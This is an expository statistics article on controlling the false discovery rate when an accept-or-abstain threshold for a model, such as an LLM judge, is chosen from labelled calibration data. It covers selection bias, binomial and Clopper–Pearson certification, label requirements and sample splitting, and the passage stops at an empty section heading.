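# Controlling the false discovery rate when a deployed model's threshold is chosen from data

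## Thresholds, false discoveries and calibration samples

When a machine-learning model scores items, an operator often sets a threshold, and the system acts only on items whose scores pass it. The rest go to a person, to a more expensive model or nowhere. The false discovery rate (FDR), a term from multiple testing, is the rate of wrong items among those that pass. To keep it below a limit, the operator needs labelled examples to estimate how often the model errs at each threshold. Operators tend to choose the threshold and measure the error rate on the same examples, which makes the reported rate too low. Statisticians have developed several corrections that hold for a finite number of examples and require no theory of how the model works, but these corrections offer different guarantees, even though they are described in similar terms.

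One current use of such thresholds is in language models that grade other models' answers. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, ask a judge model which of two responses people would prefer, repeat the question with the responses swapped, and turn the averaged preference into an uncertainty score. The judge abstains unless its uncertainty is low enough. *SafeGround* (2026) applies the same idea to models that locate where to click on a screen, and passes uncertain cases to a stronger model. Content filters that flag comments and screens that pick molecules for laboratory testing also use thresholds. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, already gave chemical screening as an example, because too many false leads would burden the next phase of work. Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning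 to Guarantees*, treat thresholds as settings that an operator can still change after training, including those that govern when a model may act on its own.

### The error rate among accepted items

Write s for an item's score, with higher meaning more confident, and t for the threshold. The system accepts an item if s ≥ t. (Many papers use an uncertainty score and accept below the threshold, which only flips the sign.) A wrong acceptance is a false discovery, and the application settles what counts as wrong: a verdict that disagrees with the human label, a molecule that turns out inactive, a harmless comment that the filter flags. For a threshold fixed in advance,

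FDR(t) = P(wrong | s ≥ t) = P(wrong and s ≥ t) / P(s ≥ t).

One minus the FDR is the precision. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, study classifiers that can decline to answer. They call the probability of answering the "coverage" and the expected loss given that the classifier answers the "selective risk". If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a right answer has a loss of 0, the selective risk is the FDR.

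As a running example, suppose an operator has 1,000 verdicts from a judge model, each with a human label. At one threshold the system accepts 300 of them, and 15 of the 300 are wrong. The observed error share is therefore 15/300, or 5%, with precision of 95% and coverage of 30%. The operator will tolerate an FDR of at most 10%. The 700 rejected verdicts do not enter the error share, so only 300 of the labels provide evidence about it. The 5% also describes only this sample, while the FDR is defined over the whole population of verdicts the judge might give, which nobody observes.

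A model can have a low error rate over all items and still have a high FDR. Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe an outlier detector that limits the chance of flagging a clean item. Suppose the limit is 1% and a site receives 10,000 comments, of which 100 are toxic. A filter that flags all 100 toxic comments and 99 of the 9,900 clean ones stays within the limit, yet almost half of its flags are wrong. Jin and Candès (2022), in *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values*, found the same problem in real data on molecules tested for activity against an HIV target, of which only 3% were active. They built prediction sets, which are lists of plausible labels that contain the true one with a chosen probability, and selected the molecules whose set held only the label "active". When the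 sets contained the true label 90% of the time overall, about 80% of the selected molecules were inactive. At 99%, more than 35% of the selected molecules were still inactive.

### Batches and multi-label outputs

Benjamini and Hochberg defined the FDR for a batch. If a system uses a threshold to accept R of m new items, and V of those accepted are wrong, the batch's false discovery proportion (FDP) is V/R, or zero if the system accepts nothing. Their FDR is the average FDP over batches.

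Storey (2003), in *The Positive False Discovery Rate*, connected this average to the conditional probability above. Let the items be independent draws from one population, let the threshold be fixed, and suppose the system accepts exactly k of the m. Because the items are independent, the scores of the others carry no information about whether a given accepted item is wrong. Each accepted item is therefore wrong with probability P(wrong | s ≥ t), the expected number of wrong ones is k times that, and the expected share is P(wrong | s ≥ t) again. The answer is the same for every k from 1 upwards, so averaging over k leaves it unchanged:

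E[FDP | R > 0] = P(wrong | s ≥ t).

Under the same assumptions it also equals E[V]/E[R], the expected number of wrong acceptances over the expected number of acceptances. Benjamini and Hochberg's average includes the empty batches, which count as zero, and so

average FDP = P(wrong | s ≥ t) × P(R > 0).

The last factor often hardly matters. If the system accepts 30% of items and a batch holds ten, at least one passes in 97% of batches. The factor matters a good deal when the threshold is strict. Storey points out that if half of all batches yield no acceptance, an average FDP of 10% means an error rate of 20% in the batches where the system accepted at least one item. Benjamini and Hochberg kept the factor because, if every item in the population is bad, every acceptance is wrong, and no procedure that ever accepts anything can hold the conditional version below 100%.

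In multi-label prediction, FDR can refer to a third quantity. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Learn then Test*, study a model that labels the objects in a photograph, returning every label whose score passes a threshold. Their FDR is the share of wrong labels within each photograph's output, averaged over photographs. Suppose one photograph gets a single label, which is wrong, and another gets nine, all correct. The per-photograph average is 50%, although only 10% of the labels are wrong. Someone who bears a loss for each wrong label cares about the 10%. The paper treats the accept-or-abstain problem separately, with P(wrong | accepted) as the error rate.

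### The calibration sample

The calibration sample is the set of labelled items on which an operator chooses or tests a threshold. These items must not come from the model's training data, since a model usually performs better on that data than on new data. Angelopoulos and Bates use about 500 items in their introductory example, and Angelopoulos and colleagues used 5,000 for an image classifier that can abstain.

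Every procedure needs an assumption that links the calibration sample to future items. A strong one is that all the items are independent draws from one population. A weaker one is exchangeability, which means that reordering the items doesn't change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one population are exchangeable, and so are items dealt out at random from a finite pool. Badshah and colleagues tested their method in this second way, splitting 2,000 labelled comparisons randomly in half 1,000 times. If the items are exchangeable and no scores tie, a new item's score is equally likely to take any rank when pooled with the calibration scores. Conformal p-values depend on this fact and rescale the rank to lie between 0 and 1. Both assumptions may fail if the calibration items come from morning traffic and the system runs in the afternoon.

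The operator also picks the target α, which is the highest tolerable FDR, and the failure probability δ, which is the permitted chance that the calibration sample leads to a false guarantee. In the running example, α is 10% and δ is 5%.

A p-value is the usual way to turn calibration errors into evidence. The hypothesis being tested is that the threshold is bad, meaning that its FDR exceeds α. A p-value computed from the sample is valid if, when this hypothesis is true, it falls at or below u with probability at most u, for every u between 0 and 1. Suppose a threshold fixed in advance accepts 20 calibration items and all 20 are right. With an FDR of 10%, this would happen with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, and a higher FDR would make it less likely. The p-value is therefore 0.12, which is above δ, so the operator cannot yet certify the threshold, even with no observed errors.

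An operator who tests many thresholds has many chances to certify a bad one. The probability of certifying at least one bad threshold is the family-wise error rate. Certifying a bad threshold is the operator's mistake about the system, and it is easy to confuse with a false discovery, which occurs when the system accepts a wrong item.

### Three promises

Papers on this problem state guarantees of three kinds. In the table, t̂ is the threshold that a procedure picks from the calibration sample.

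| Promise | Formal statement | Source of chance |
|---|---|---|
| High-probability guarantee | P( FDR(t̂) ≤ α ) ≥ 1 − δ | The calibration sample |
| Average guarantee | E[wrong acceptances] / E[acceptances] ≤ α | The calibration sample and the new items |
| Bound on one batch | P( FDP ≤ bound ) ≥ 1 − δ | The calibration sample and the batch |

If 100 operators each drew their own 1,000 calibration items from the same population and ran the same procedure, the high-probability guarantee means we could expect at least 95 of them to avoid deploying a threshold whose true FDR exceeds 10%. The others would have no way of knowing that their threshold exceeded the limit. Geifman and El-Yaniv sought this kind of guarantee with δ at 0.1%. On ImageNet, they guaranteed a 2% rate of missing the right label in five guesses, while the classifier still answered almost 60% of the time. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge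 for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) offers a guarantee of the same form for a system that accepts or rejects answers to mathematical problems. One way to obtain such a guarantee is to use a simultaneous bound, an upper limit on the FDR that holds at all candidate thresholds together with probability at least 1 − δ, so the operator may pick freely among them.

The average guarantee means that, in the long run, at most 10% of the new items accepted across all operators' systems are wrongly accepted. If half the operators have an FDR of 4%, the other half have 16%, and all accept equally often, the pooled rate is exactly 10%, so the guarantee holds even though half the operators exceed the target. Badshah and colleagues state a guarantee of this kind. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large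 Language Models*, stress that it does not cover each realised threshold. They also construct an exact counterexample, with independent draws, in which the selection rule that *SCOPE* borrows from earlier work misses even the average target.

A bound on one batch concerns the items that the system processes. The population FDR does not determine the false discovery proportion (FDP) in that batch. If the true FDR is 5% and the system accepts 20 items, three or more are wrong about 7.5% of the time, which puts the batch's FDP above 10%. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the standard method for batches, keeps only the average FDP below a limit. Song, Jin and Candès (2026), in *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference*, instead bound the realised FDP with high probability, at all thresholds simultaneously.

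Which guarantee is worth its drawbacks depends on the use. A firm that calibrates once and then uses the same threshold for a year relies on a single calibration sample, so it has the most reason to want the high-probability guarantee. A laboratory with a single library of molecules cares about the false discoveries in that library.

### Why the rate can rise with the threshold

One would expect a stricter threshold to mean fewer errors, and in absolute numbers it does. Raising the threshold can only remove items from the accepted set, so the count of accepted items and the count of wrong ones can only fall or stay put. Their ratio is free to move either way. Take eight labelled items, in order of score:

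| Score of the item | Label | Accepted if the threshold equals this score | Wrong among them | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | right | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| 0.68 | right | 7 | 2 | 29% |
| 0.74 | wrong | 6 | 2 | 33% |
| 0.81 | right | 5 | 1 | 20% |
| 0.86 | right | 4 | 1 | 25% |
| 0.90 | right | 3 | 1 | 33% |
| 0.93 | wrong | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.97 | right | 1 | 0 | 0% |

Raising the threshold past a correct item increases the share of errors among the items above it, as long as an error remains there, while raising it past an error lowers the share. Thresholds of 0.60, 0.81, 0.86 and 0.97 meet a target of 25%, but the ones in between do not.

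Small samples exaggerate the effect, but it does not vanish in a large population. Raising the threshold slightly removes a thin band of items just above the old threshold. The FDR falls if the error rate in that band is higher than the FDR of the whole accepted set, and rises if it is lower. So if higher scores always go with fewer errors, the FDR never rises with the threshold. This is roughly true for a decent model, and Angelopoulos and colleagues call the rate nearly monotone. The exceptions come from errors with high scores, which a judge model can produce if it favours whichever response it reads first. If the 100 highest-scoring verdicts in the running example contain 10 of the 15 errors, a threshold that keeps only those 100 raises the observed share of errors from 5% to 10%.

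Several procedures use an equivalent linear form of the target. This form scores each wrong acceptance as 1 − α, each right one as −α, and each rejected item as zero. The expected score is at most zero exactly when the FDR is at most α (provided the system accepts anything). For the running example, the sum is 15 × 0.9 − 285 × 0.1 = −15, well below zero. Lowering the threshold to accept one more verdict reduces the sum by 0.1 if the verdict is right and raises it by 0.9 if it is wrong, so one error offsets nine right verdicts.

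A monotone loss only rises or only falls as the threshold increases, and the linear score is plainly not monotone. This rules out the simplest tools. Conformal risk control, a standard method for average guarantees, needs a loss that never increases as the threshold becomes more cautious. The share of an image's true labels that a model misses qualifies, since accepting more labels never increases it, but the FDR does not. An operator also cannot assume that every threshold stricter than a good one is good. The obvious alternative is to scan the calibration sample for the lowest threshold whose observed share of false discoveries meets the target, but some of the dips this scan finds are due to chance.

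## How picking a threshold on the sample raises the false discovery rate

Scanning for the lowest passing threshold is a natural choice, because a lower threshold lets the system act on more items. The rule is

t̂ = the lowest t for which (wrong calibration items with s ≥ t) / (calibration items with s ≥ t) ≤ α.

Kang, Gan and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Selection with Guarantees using Proxies*, describe picking a threshold on the sample as the method of two earlier systems that search large datasets with a cheap model. *What Should We Remove?* (2026) uses a version of this method to decide which training examples are close enough to a test question to delete. Five candidate thresholds were fixed before any label was examined, and the paper used the most inclusive one with an observed precision of at least 90%.

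In the running example, 15 of 300 accepted verdicts are wrong. That is 5%, half the target, so the rule keeps lowering the threshold. If the next 100 verdicts contain 25 errors, the rule can accept all 400, with 40 wrong, which is exactly the 10% target and leaves the operator no margin.

The observed share can rise and fall as the threshold loosens, so the result also depends on how one scans the thresholds. *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025) lists the rule as a heuristic baseline and describes a search that starts at the strictest threshold and loosens it until the observed share exceeds α. The paper's formula, however, takes the loosest passing threshold anywhere on the list. For the eight scored items above and a target of 25%, the search as described stops at 0.97 and accepts one item, while the formula gives 0.60 and accepts all eight. The formula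 is more likely to select a threshold that passes by chance, because any dip below the target is enough.

### A worked example

For a threshold fixed in advance, the observed share of errors is an unbiased estimate of the FDR, so overestimates and underestimates cancel on average. The rule biases the estimates of the thresholds that pass, because the operator discards any threshold whose estimate is above α. A threshold whose true FDR exceeds α therefore passes only when its estimate is too low.

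Suppose a threshold has a true FDR of 12% and accepts 200 calibration items. The number of errors among them follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 24 and a standard deviation of about 4.6. With a target of 10%, the threshold passes if at most 20 of the 200 are wrong:

P(at most 20 wrong) = Σ C(200, k) × 0.12ᵏ × 0.88²⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 0 to 20, = 0.227.

So a threshold that should fail still passes in 23% of calibration samples. In those samples it has 18 errors on average, and the operator reports an FDR of about 9%, which is three percentage points too low.

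With ten such candidates, each with its own 200 items, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.773¹⁰, or 92%, even though none of them meets the target. The lowest of the ten observed shares is 8.6% on average.

Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026) review the problem in *Inference conditional on selection* and trace it back at least to a warning from 1949. In one simulation, they pick the candidate with the largest observed value and compute an ordinary 90% confidence interval for its true value. The interval contains the true value less than 1% of the time when there are no true differences between the candidates, but 89% of the time when the differences are strong, because the same candidate is then nearly always picked and selection hardly matters. For thresholds, the bias should therefore be worst when many candidates have error rates close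 to the target.

The rule can also violate the target without a long list of bad candidates. Suppose the FDR falls steadily as the threshold rises, and equals exactly 10% at a threshold t* that accepts 200 items. The observed share of false discoveries at t* is at most 10% in 56% of samples. In those samples, the rule returns t* or a lower threshold, and every lower threshold violates the target. With closely spaced candidates, the chosen threshold therefore violates the target about half the time, which is about ten times as often as a permitted failure probability of 5% allows. More labels bring t̂ closer to t*, which makes the typical violation smaller, but violations remain about as frequent.

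Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) measured a similar problem in *JEV-as-a-Judge*. A cheap judge model decides the cases where it is confident, and the rest go to GPT-6. They chose the most permissive threshold that loses at most two points of accuracy compared with GPT-6 alone. When they applied this limit to the observed loss on about 100 labelled items, the true loss exceeded two points about 45% of the time. When they instead required a pessimistic estimate of the loss to stay within the limit, this fell to about 5%. They measured accuracy over all items rather than the FDR, but the selection rule has the same form.

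### Overlapping thresholds and small accepted sets

The calculation with ten candidates overstates the problem for thresholds on a single score. A looser threshold accepts everything a stricter one does and more, so their observed shares tend to err in the same direction. If the stricter threshold accepts j items, the looser one accepts k, and the error rate is the same throughout, the correlation between the two observed shares is √(j/k). For 190 and 200 items the correlation is 0.97, so the second threshold adds very little extra chance of a lucky result.

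If the stricter threshold selects 100 items and the looser one selects those plus 100 more, the correlation between their estimated FDRs is 0.71. Suppose the true FDR is 12% at both thresholds. The stricter one passes in 33% of samples, and at least one of the two passes in 39%. If the looser threshold had 200 separate items, at least one would pass in 48%.

Overlap offers little protection at strict thresholds, which accept few items. The observed share of false discoveries has a standard deviation of √(FDR × (1 − FDR) / k), where k is the number of accepted calibration items. Even with 1,000 labels, k may be only 20 at a strict threshold. The table gives the chance that a threshold with a true FDR above 10% meets a 10% target on the sample.

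| Calibration items accepted | True FDR of 12% | True FDR of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 56% | 21% |
| 50 | 44% | 5% |
| 200 | 23% | under 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 3% | practically zero |

With 200 accepted items, the rule may allow a threshold that is slightly too loose, but it almost never allows one with twice the permitted error rate. With 20 accepted items, it allows a threshold that bad about one time in five.

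In the extreme case, the score carries no information and the FDR is 12% at every threshold. The highest-scoring item is right 88% of the time, and a threshold that accepts only this item then has an observed share of errors of zero. An unrestricted scan would therefore return a threshold in at least 88% of samples, and it would always be a bad one. Li and colleagues found such a score when their cheap judge assessed prose without a reference answer. Its confidence was no better than chance at separating right verdicts from wrong ones. Requiring a minimum number of accepted items would rule out the smallest sets, but the bias at 200 items would remain.

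In medical screening, the bias shrinks as the sample grows. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* reports how far accuracy estimates are off when researchers choose the best-looking cutoff on a depression questionnaire and evaluate it on the same people. In samples of 100, the estimates overstate sensitivity, the share of people with depression whom the questionnaire catches, by 6.4 percentage points on average. The excess is 4.9 points at 200 people, 2.2 at 500 and 1.8 at 1,000. Estimates of specificity, the share of people without depression who screen negative, stay within about one point of the truth. Sensitivity is probably more biased because people with depression are a minority in such samples, so its estimate is based on fewer observations.

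### Measured violations

Kang and colleagues tested the uncorrected rule on searches for rare items, such as the few photographs of hummingbirds in a large image collection. They set a precision target of 90%, which is an FDR of 10%, and repeated the search 100 times. Precision was below 65% in more than half of the runs and as low as 20% in some. Across their experiments, the uncorrected rules missed their targets up to 80% of the time. These misses are far larger than those in the worked example, probably because a random sample of such data contains very few matching items, so the operator judges each strict threshold on a handful of labels.

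Real dips in the FDR could also mislead a scan, but they seem to matter less than noise. *Cut Costs, Not Accuracy* (Zeighami, Shankar and Parameswaran, 2025) plots the true precision at each threshold for six real datasets, and precision mostly falls steadily as the threshold loosens.

An operator can also go wrong with a proper error bound, by forgetting that the data chose the threshold. Nguyen, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Adaptive Tradeoffs among Multiple Risks in Distribution-Free Prediction*, measured the effect on MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. They trained a network to say which of 80 kinds of object appear in a photograph. In each run they

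- drew n calibration images and chose the threshold with the lowest sum of observed false negative and false positive rates;
- computed an upper bound on the false negative rate at that threshold, using a formula that is valid with 90% probability for a threshold fixed in advance;
- took this bound as the tolerance α, and compared it with the false negative rate on held-out images.

Across 20,000 runs, the false negative rate exceeded the tolerance 14% of the time, against a permitted 10%. With so many runs, chance can't explain the difference. The result was the same for n = 300 and n = 500.

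This experiment concerns the false negative rate, the share of the objects in a photograph that the classifier misses, and not the FDR. The researchers also picked the tolerance after seeing the data, whereas the operator in the running example fixes 10% beforehand. Changing α after seeing the result of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is a similar mistake. The excess of four points is mild compared with the worked example, as one would expect, because the thresholds overlap heavily and the selection only partly favors a low false negative rate. Still, a bound with a stated failure probability of 10% failed more often than that. Nguyen and colleagues address this by using bounds that hold at all thresholds simultaneously.

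Farzaneh and Simeone report a much larger effect, though it is harder to interpret. They choose among 12 configurations of an image classifier, with a 20% limit on overall error. The configuration with the lowest observed error exceeded the limit in 53% of runs, compared with 3% for the configuration chosen by a procedure that tests each candidate. They attribute the difference to selection bias. But in the one run they report in detail, with 10,000 calibration images, both methods would choose the same configuration, whose observed error is 16.1%. Selection among these 12 candidates could hardly cause so many failures at that sample size. The 53% probably reflects smaller calibration samples or noise in the evaluation, and is weak evidence of how large the bias would be elsewhere.

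A related problem arises when many sites test hypotheses and a centre decides which to count as discoveries. In greedy aggregation, each site divides its range of p-values into short intervals and sends the centre the number of p-values in each. The centre accepts the fullest intervals first and stops when the estimated share of false discoveries exceeds the target. Pournaderi (2026), in *Finite-Sample FDR Control for Greedy Aggregation over Networks*, points out that the centre uses the same counts to rank the intervals and to estimate this share. An interval that is full by chance therefore looks as if it contains real discoveries. In one illustration, six intervals contain an average of ten p-values each, none from a real effect. The three fullest contain 36 in total, but the estimated number of false discoveries among them is only 30.

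In Pournaderi's simulations, the FDR (measured as the average FDP) stayed between 21% and 26%, above the 20% target, as the number of sites without any real effects grew from 0 to 600. Pournaderi proves that selection biases the counts upward, but says this doesn't establish that the bias caused the excess. A variant that ranks intervals on one half of the data and estimates errors on the other had an FDR of about 9%. This doesn't establish the cause either, because the variant also halves the target within each half.

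### A guarantee claimed for the uncorrected rule

Shrestha and Kim (2026) use the uncorrected rule in *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains*. They have language models extract terms, such as drug names and clinical findings, from drug labels and chest X-ray reports. The system accepts an extraction if the model's confidence passes a threshold, and flags the rest for human review. They split the extractions at random into a calibration half and a test half, and choose the lowest threshold whose observed FDR on the calibration half is at most α. They claim this guarantees that the expected share of wrong extractions among those accepted is at most α.

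Shrestha and Kim give no proof of this. They cite an earlier method, risk-controlling prediction sets, but that method compares an upper confidence bound with the target, while they compare the observed rate itself. The earlier method also requires a monotone loss, and the FDR is not monotone.

The claim is false in general, for example when the score is uninformative. If 12% of extractions are wrong at every confidence level and α is 10%, an accepted extraction is wrong with probability 12% whichever threshold the rule picks. The error rate among accepted extractions, averaged over all occasions when the system accepts any, is then also 12%, which exceeds α.

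Their measurements are more informative than the claimed guarantee. On the drug labels, only 2.3% of all extractions were wrong, so a single threshold with a target of 3% or more could accept everything. With separate thresholds for each section of the label and a target of 5%, the FDR for drug interactions was 5.2% on the test half, a negligible miss. The X-ray reports were harder:

| Target α | GPT-4.1, FDR on the test half | Llama-4-Maverick, FDR on the test half |
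|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.4% | 13.0% |
| 15% | 15.1% | 15.1% |
| 20% | 19.5% | 15.1% |
| 25% | 19.8% | 15.1% |

At the 10% target, the false discovery rate on the test set was 12.4% for GPT-4.1 and 13.0% for Llama-4-Maverick. The published precision and recall imply that these rates come from roughly 660 and 1,080 accepted extractions, respectively. One random split can't disprove a guarantee about an average, but rates this high would be unusual in samples of that size if the true rates were 10%, though less so if errors cluster within reports.

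The split seems to have been unlucky for Llama-4-Maverick. Across all the reports, 13.5% of its extractions were wrong, but in the test half, with nearly everything accepted, 15.1% were. The calibration half must therefore have had an error rate of about 12%. Shrestha and Kim tuned the threshold on this easier half, and their rule included no margin in case the other half was harder. GPT-4.1's error rate was about the same in both halves, so the split doesn't explain its excess.

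The test half revealed the problem because labels that play no part in choosing a threshold give an unbiased estimate of its FDR. *What Should We Remove?* protects its held-out labels by committing to report a failure if no candidate meets the target, rather than relax the target or consult those labels. But holding out labels corrects only the reported rate, and the chosen threshold may still be too loose. If an operator sees 12.4% on the test half, raises the threshold and measures again on the same items, the test half has become another calibration sample.

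## Certifying one threshold that was fixed in advance

Suppose the operator in the running example chose the threshold before seeing any labels, perhaps because an earlier project used it. Luck in the calibration sample then couldn't have affected the choice, so the operator can use a standard test to check whether 15 errors among 300 accepted verdicts are few enough to certify an FDR of at most 10%.

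### The exact binomial test

The number of accepted items varies from sample to sample, but the test can treat it as fixed. If the threshold accepts k calibration items, they are independent draws from the population of accepted items, and each is wrong with probability FDR(t). The number of errors therefore follows a binomial distribution, Bin(k, FDR(t)). *COIN* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) proves this for language models that answer only when their uncertainty is low. The argument requires independent items, so *Certified by Abstention* (Balaji, 2026), which tests whether scores can pick out correct solutions to maths problems, uses only one solution per problem, although the models produced several.

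With e errors among the k accepted items, the p-value is

p = P(Bin(k, α) ≤ e) = Σ C(k, j) × αʲ × (1 − α)ᵏ⁻ʲ, summed over j = 0 to e.

The formula uses α because that is the hardest case to rule out. A higher FDR would make so few errors even less likely. The p-value is valid for every k, so it's also valid when k is random.

For 15 errors in 300 and a target of 10%, p = 0.0013. A threshold with an FDR of 10% would produce this few errors in only about one sample in 800, so the operator can certify the threshold at δ = 5%. The threshold would have passed with up to 21 errors (p = 0.046), an observed share of 7%, but not with 22 (p = 0.070).

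### The Clopper–Pearson bound

The same calculation gives an upper bound on the FDR. Instead of fixing the rate at α, the operator looks for the rate b that solves

P(Bin(k, b) ≤ e) = δ.

If the true error rate were above b, the probability of seeing so few errors would be below δ. Clopper and Pearson published this bound in 1934. Statistical software computes it as the 1 − δ quantile of a Beta(e + 1, k − e) distribution. If every accepted item is wrong, the bound is 1. In the running example, the bound is 7.6%. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) uses the same bound for a judge model that may abstain.

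The bound is at most α exactly when the p-value is at most δ, so both lead to the same certification decision. The bound also shows the margin below the target. If the target was 10% and the bound is 7.6%, the operator may report 7.6%, because the bound doesn't depend on the target. However, Farzaneh and Simeone warn that setting the failure probability δ equal to the observed p-value gives no valid guarantee.

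Simpler formulas can be much weaker. The basic Hoeffding bound adds √(ln(1/δ) / 2k), here 7.1 percentage points, to the observed share. This gives 12.1%, which is too high for the operator to certify the threshold. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) compares the two bounds and considers the exact one often more suitable when the accepted set is small. No test of the error count is better than the binomial test, unless it adds randomness of its own. Balaji cites a classical theorem that the binomial test is the most powerful, and found that neither of two alternatives accepted more answers in any of 21 combinations of model and score.

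### Losses between 0 and 1

The binomial test needs each item to be simply right or wrong. The share of wrong labels in a photograph's output can be 0.25, say, so the total over photographs is no longer binomial. Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, combine two inequalities for this case, and Angelopoulos and colleagues turn the result into a p-value. For n losses with an observed average r, the Hoeffding–Bentkus p-value is the smaller of

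- exp(−n × h), where h = r ln(r/α) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − α)), if r is below α (otherwise h = 0);
- 2.718 × P(Bin(n, α) ≤ nr), with nr rounded up.

The first term is a sharper form of Hoeffding's inequality. The second comes from Bentkus, who showed that the binomial is the worst case for losses between 0 and 1, up to a factor of e ≈ 2.718. The smaller of the two terms is a valid p-value because both are upper bounds on the same probability, though taking the smaller of two p-values is not normally valid.

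The table compares the methods for 300 losses that average 5%.

| Method | Losses it allows | p-value for a 10% target | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact binomial | 0 or 1 | 0.0013 | 7.6% |
| Hoeffding–Bentkus | anything from 0 to 1 | 0.0034 | 8.3% |
| Basic Hoeffding | anything from 0 to 1 | 0.22 | 12.1% |

For right-or-wrong verdicts, the operator should use the exact test, as both papers recommend. The operator should also avoid testing the linear score over all 1,000 items. Rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, that score is 1 for a wrong acceptance, 0 for a right one and 0.1 for each of the 700 rejected items. Its average is 0.085 and the Hoeffding–Bentkus p-value is about 0.17, so this test does not certify the threshold, even though the data are the same.

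The method's main weakness, as the 700 identical scores show, is that it ignores how much the losses vary. For losses that can take values other than 0 and 1, Bates and colleagues recommend a different bound, due to Waudby-Smith and Ramdas. It is based on an imaginary gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets, item by item, that the losses will average less than some rate R. If R is the true average, the game is fair, and the probability that the gambler's money ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. The bound is the lowest R at which the money reaches 1/δ. The gambler bets more when past losses have varied little. If each of 300 photographs had exactly 5% wrong labels, this bound would be 6.0%, while Hoeffding–Bentkus would still give 8.3%.

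### How many labels a certificate needs

If none of the k accepted items is wrong, the p-value is (1 − α)ᵏ. It is at most δ when

k ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α).

*Sample Compression Unleashed* (2024) derives the matching upper bound, 1 − δ^(1/k). At δ = 5%, the minimum is roughly 3 divided by the target. Each error raises it:

| Target α | Accepted items needed with no errors | With 1 error | With 5 errors | Labels needed with no errors, if the threshold accepts 1% of items |
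|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 103 | 2,900 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 208 | 5,900 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 1,049 | 29,900 |

The last column is an average, so with 2,900 random labels the threshold accepts fewer than 29 items nearly half the time. The operator would need about 3,800 labels to reach 29 with 95% probability. Because scoring requires no labels, the operator can label far fewer items by scoring thousands of unlabelled ones and labelling only those that pass. The binomial argument still holds because it never uses the labels of rejected items. This works only once the threshold is fixed, because an operator who is still comparing thresholds needs labels for every item that the lowest one accepts.

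With the minimum of 29 accepted items, a threshold with a true FDR of 5%, half the target, usually fails, because only 23% of samples contain no errors. With 300 accepted items, it passes 95% of the time. To bring the upper bound within a tenth of the true rate, Bates and colleagues suggest roughly 1,000 losses for a limit of 10%, a few thousand for 1% and 10,000 for 0.1%. For a system that can abstain, these are counts of accepted items.

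Balaji used less data, with between 67 and 158 labelled maths problems for each of seven language models. The study also considered up to 20 thresholds per model, which further raises the minimum number of error-free accepted solutions needed for a certificate. At a target of 5%, that minimum was 104, more than the entire calibration sample for four of the models. The procedure almost always abstained, and on average accepted fewer than 0.1% of solutions.

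When few thresholds pass, a certificate is also more likely to be wrong than δ suggests. Suppose 100 teams each test one threshold against a 10% target, using 29 accepted items. The true FDR is just above 10% for 90 of the thresholds and 5% for the other ten. About four of the bad thresholds and two of the good ones pass, so roughly two thirds of the certificates are wrong, even though each test had less than a 5% chance of certifying a bad threshold. With 300 accepted items per test, about four bad thresholds and nine or ten good ones would pass.

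Balaji gives the general limit: if a procedure issues a certificate with probability P, an issued certificate can be wrong with probability up to δ/P. In one simulated setting with 78 labelled problems, the procedure issued a certificate in 0.4% of samples, and 69% of those certificates were wrong. But the errors were mostly small. In the settings with enough failures to measure, the true error rate typically exceeded the target by 4% to 12% of the target, so a 10% target would mean an FDR of 10.4% to 11.2%.

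### Splitting the sample

Most operators don't have a threshold in advance and want to use the data to choose one. The Clopper–Pearson bound doesn't cover a threshold chosen on the same labels used to compute the bound. *Symmetry-Aware Likelihood-Orbit Aggregation for Selective Left-Right Claim Verification* (2026) computes the bound at every candidate threshold and, among those that pass, keeps the one that accepts the most items, so it claims no finite-sample guarantee.

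Sample splitting solves the problem with one extra step. The operator randomly divides the labelled items into two parts, picks a threshold on the first by any method, and runs the binomial test once on the second. The test is valid because the threshold was fixed without using the second part's labels.

The drawback is that fewer labels count as evidence. If the operator splits the 1,000 verdicts in half and picks the same threshold, the second half contains about 150 accepted verdicts with seven or eight errors. With seven errors, the p-value rises from 0.0013 to 0.014 and the upper bound from 7.6% to 8.6%. With eight, they rise to 0.031 and 9.4%. The threshold still passes, but narrowly. The next table shows how often a threshold with a true FDR of 5% would pass.

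| Labels for choosing | Labels for certifying | Accepted items among the latter | Errors allowed | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 300 | 21 | 95% |
| 200 | 800 | 240 | 16 | 90% |
| 500 | 500 | 150 | 8 | 66% |

The even split is slightly unlucky here, because four more accepted items would allow a ninth error and raise the chance to 76%. Even so, it seems better to use most of the labels for certifying. But choosing the threshold with only 200 labels leaves about 60 accepted items to judge it on, which makes the choice noisier.

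The guarantee holds however the operator chooses a threshold on the first part, but a poor choice can waste the second part on a test that fails. The uncorrected rule, for instance, often picks a threshold that the test is designed to reject. If the second part has 150 accepted items, the observed share of false discoveries among them must be 5.3% or less to pass, so the operator should aim for about 5% or lower when choosing on the first part.

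### Why a second look voids the certificate

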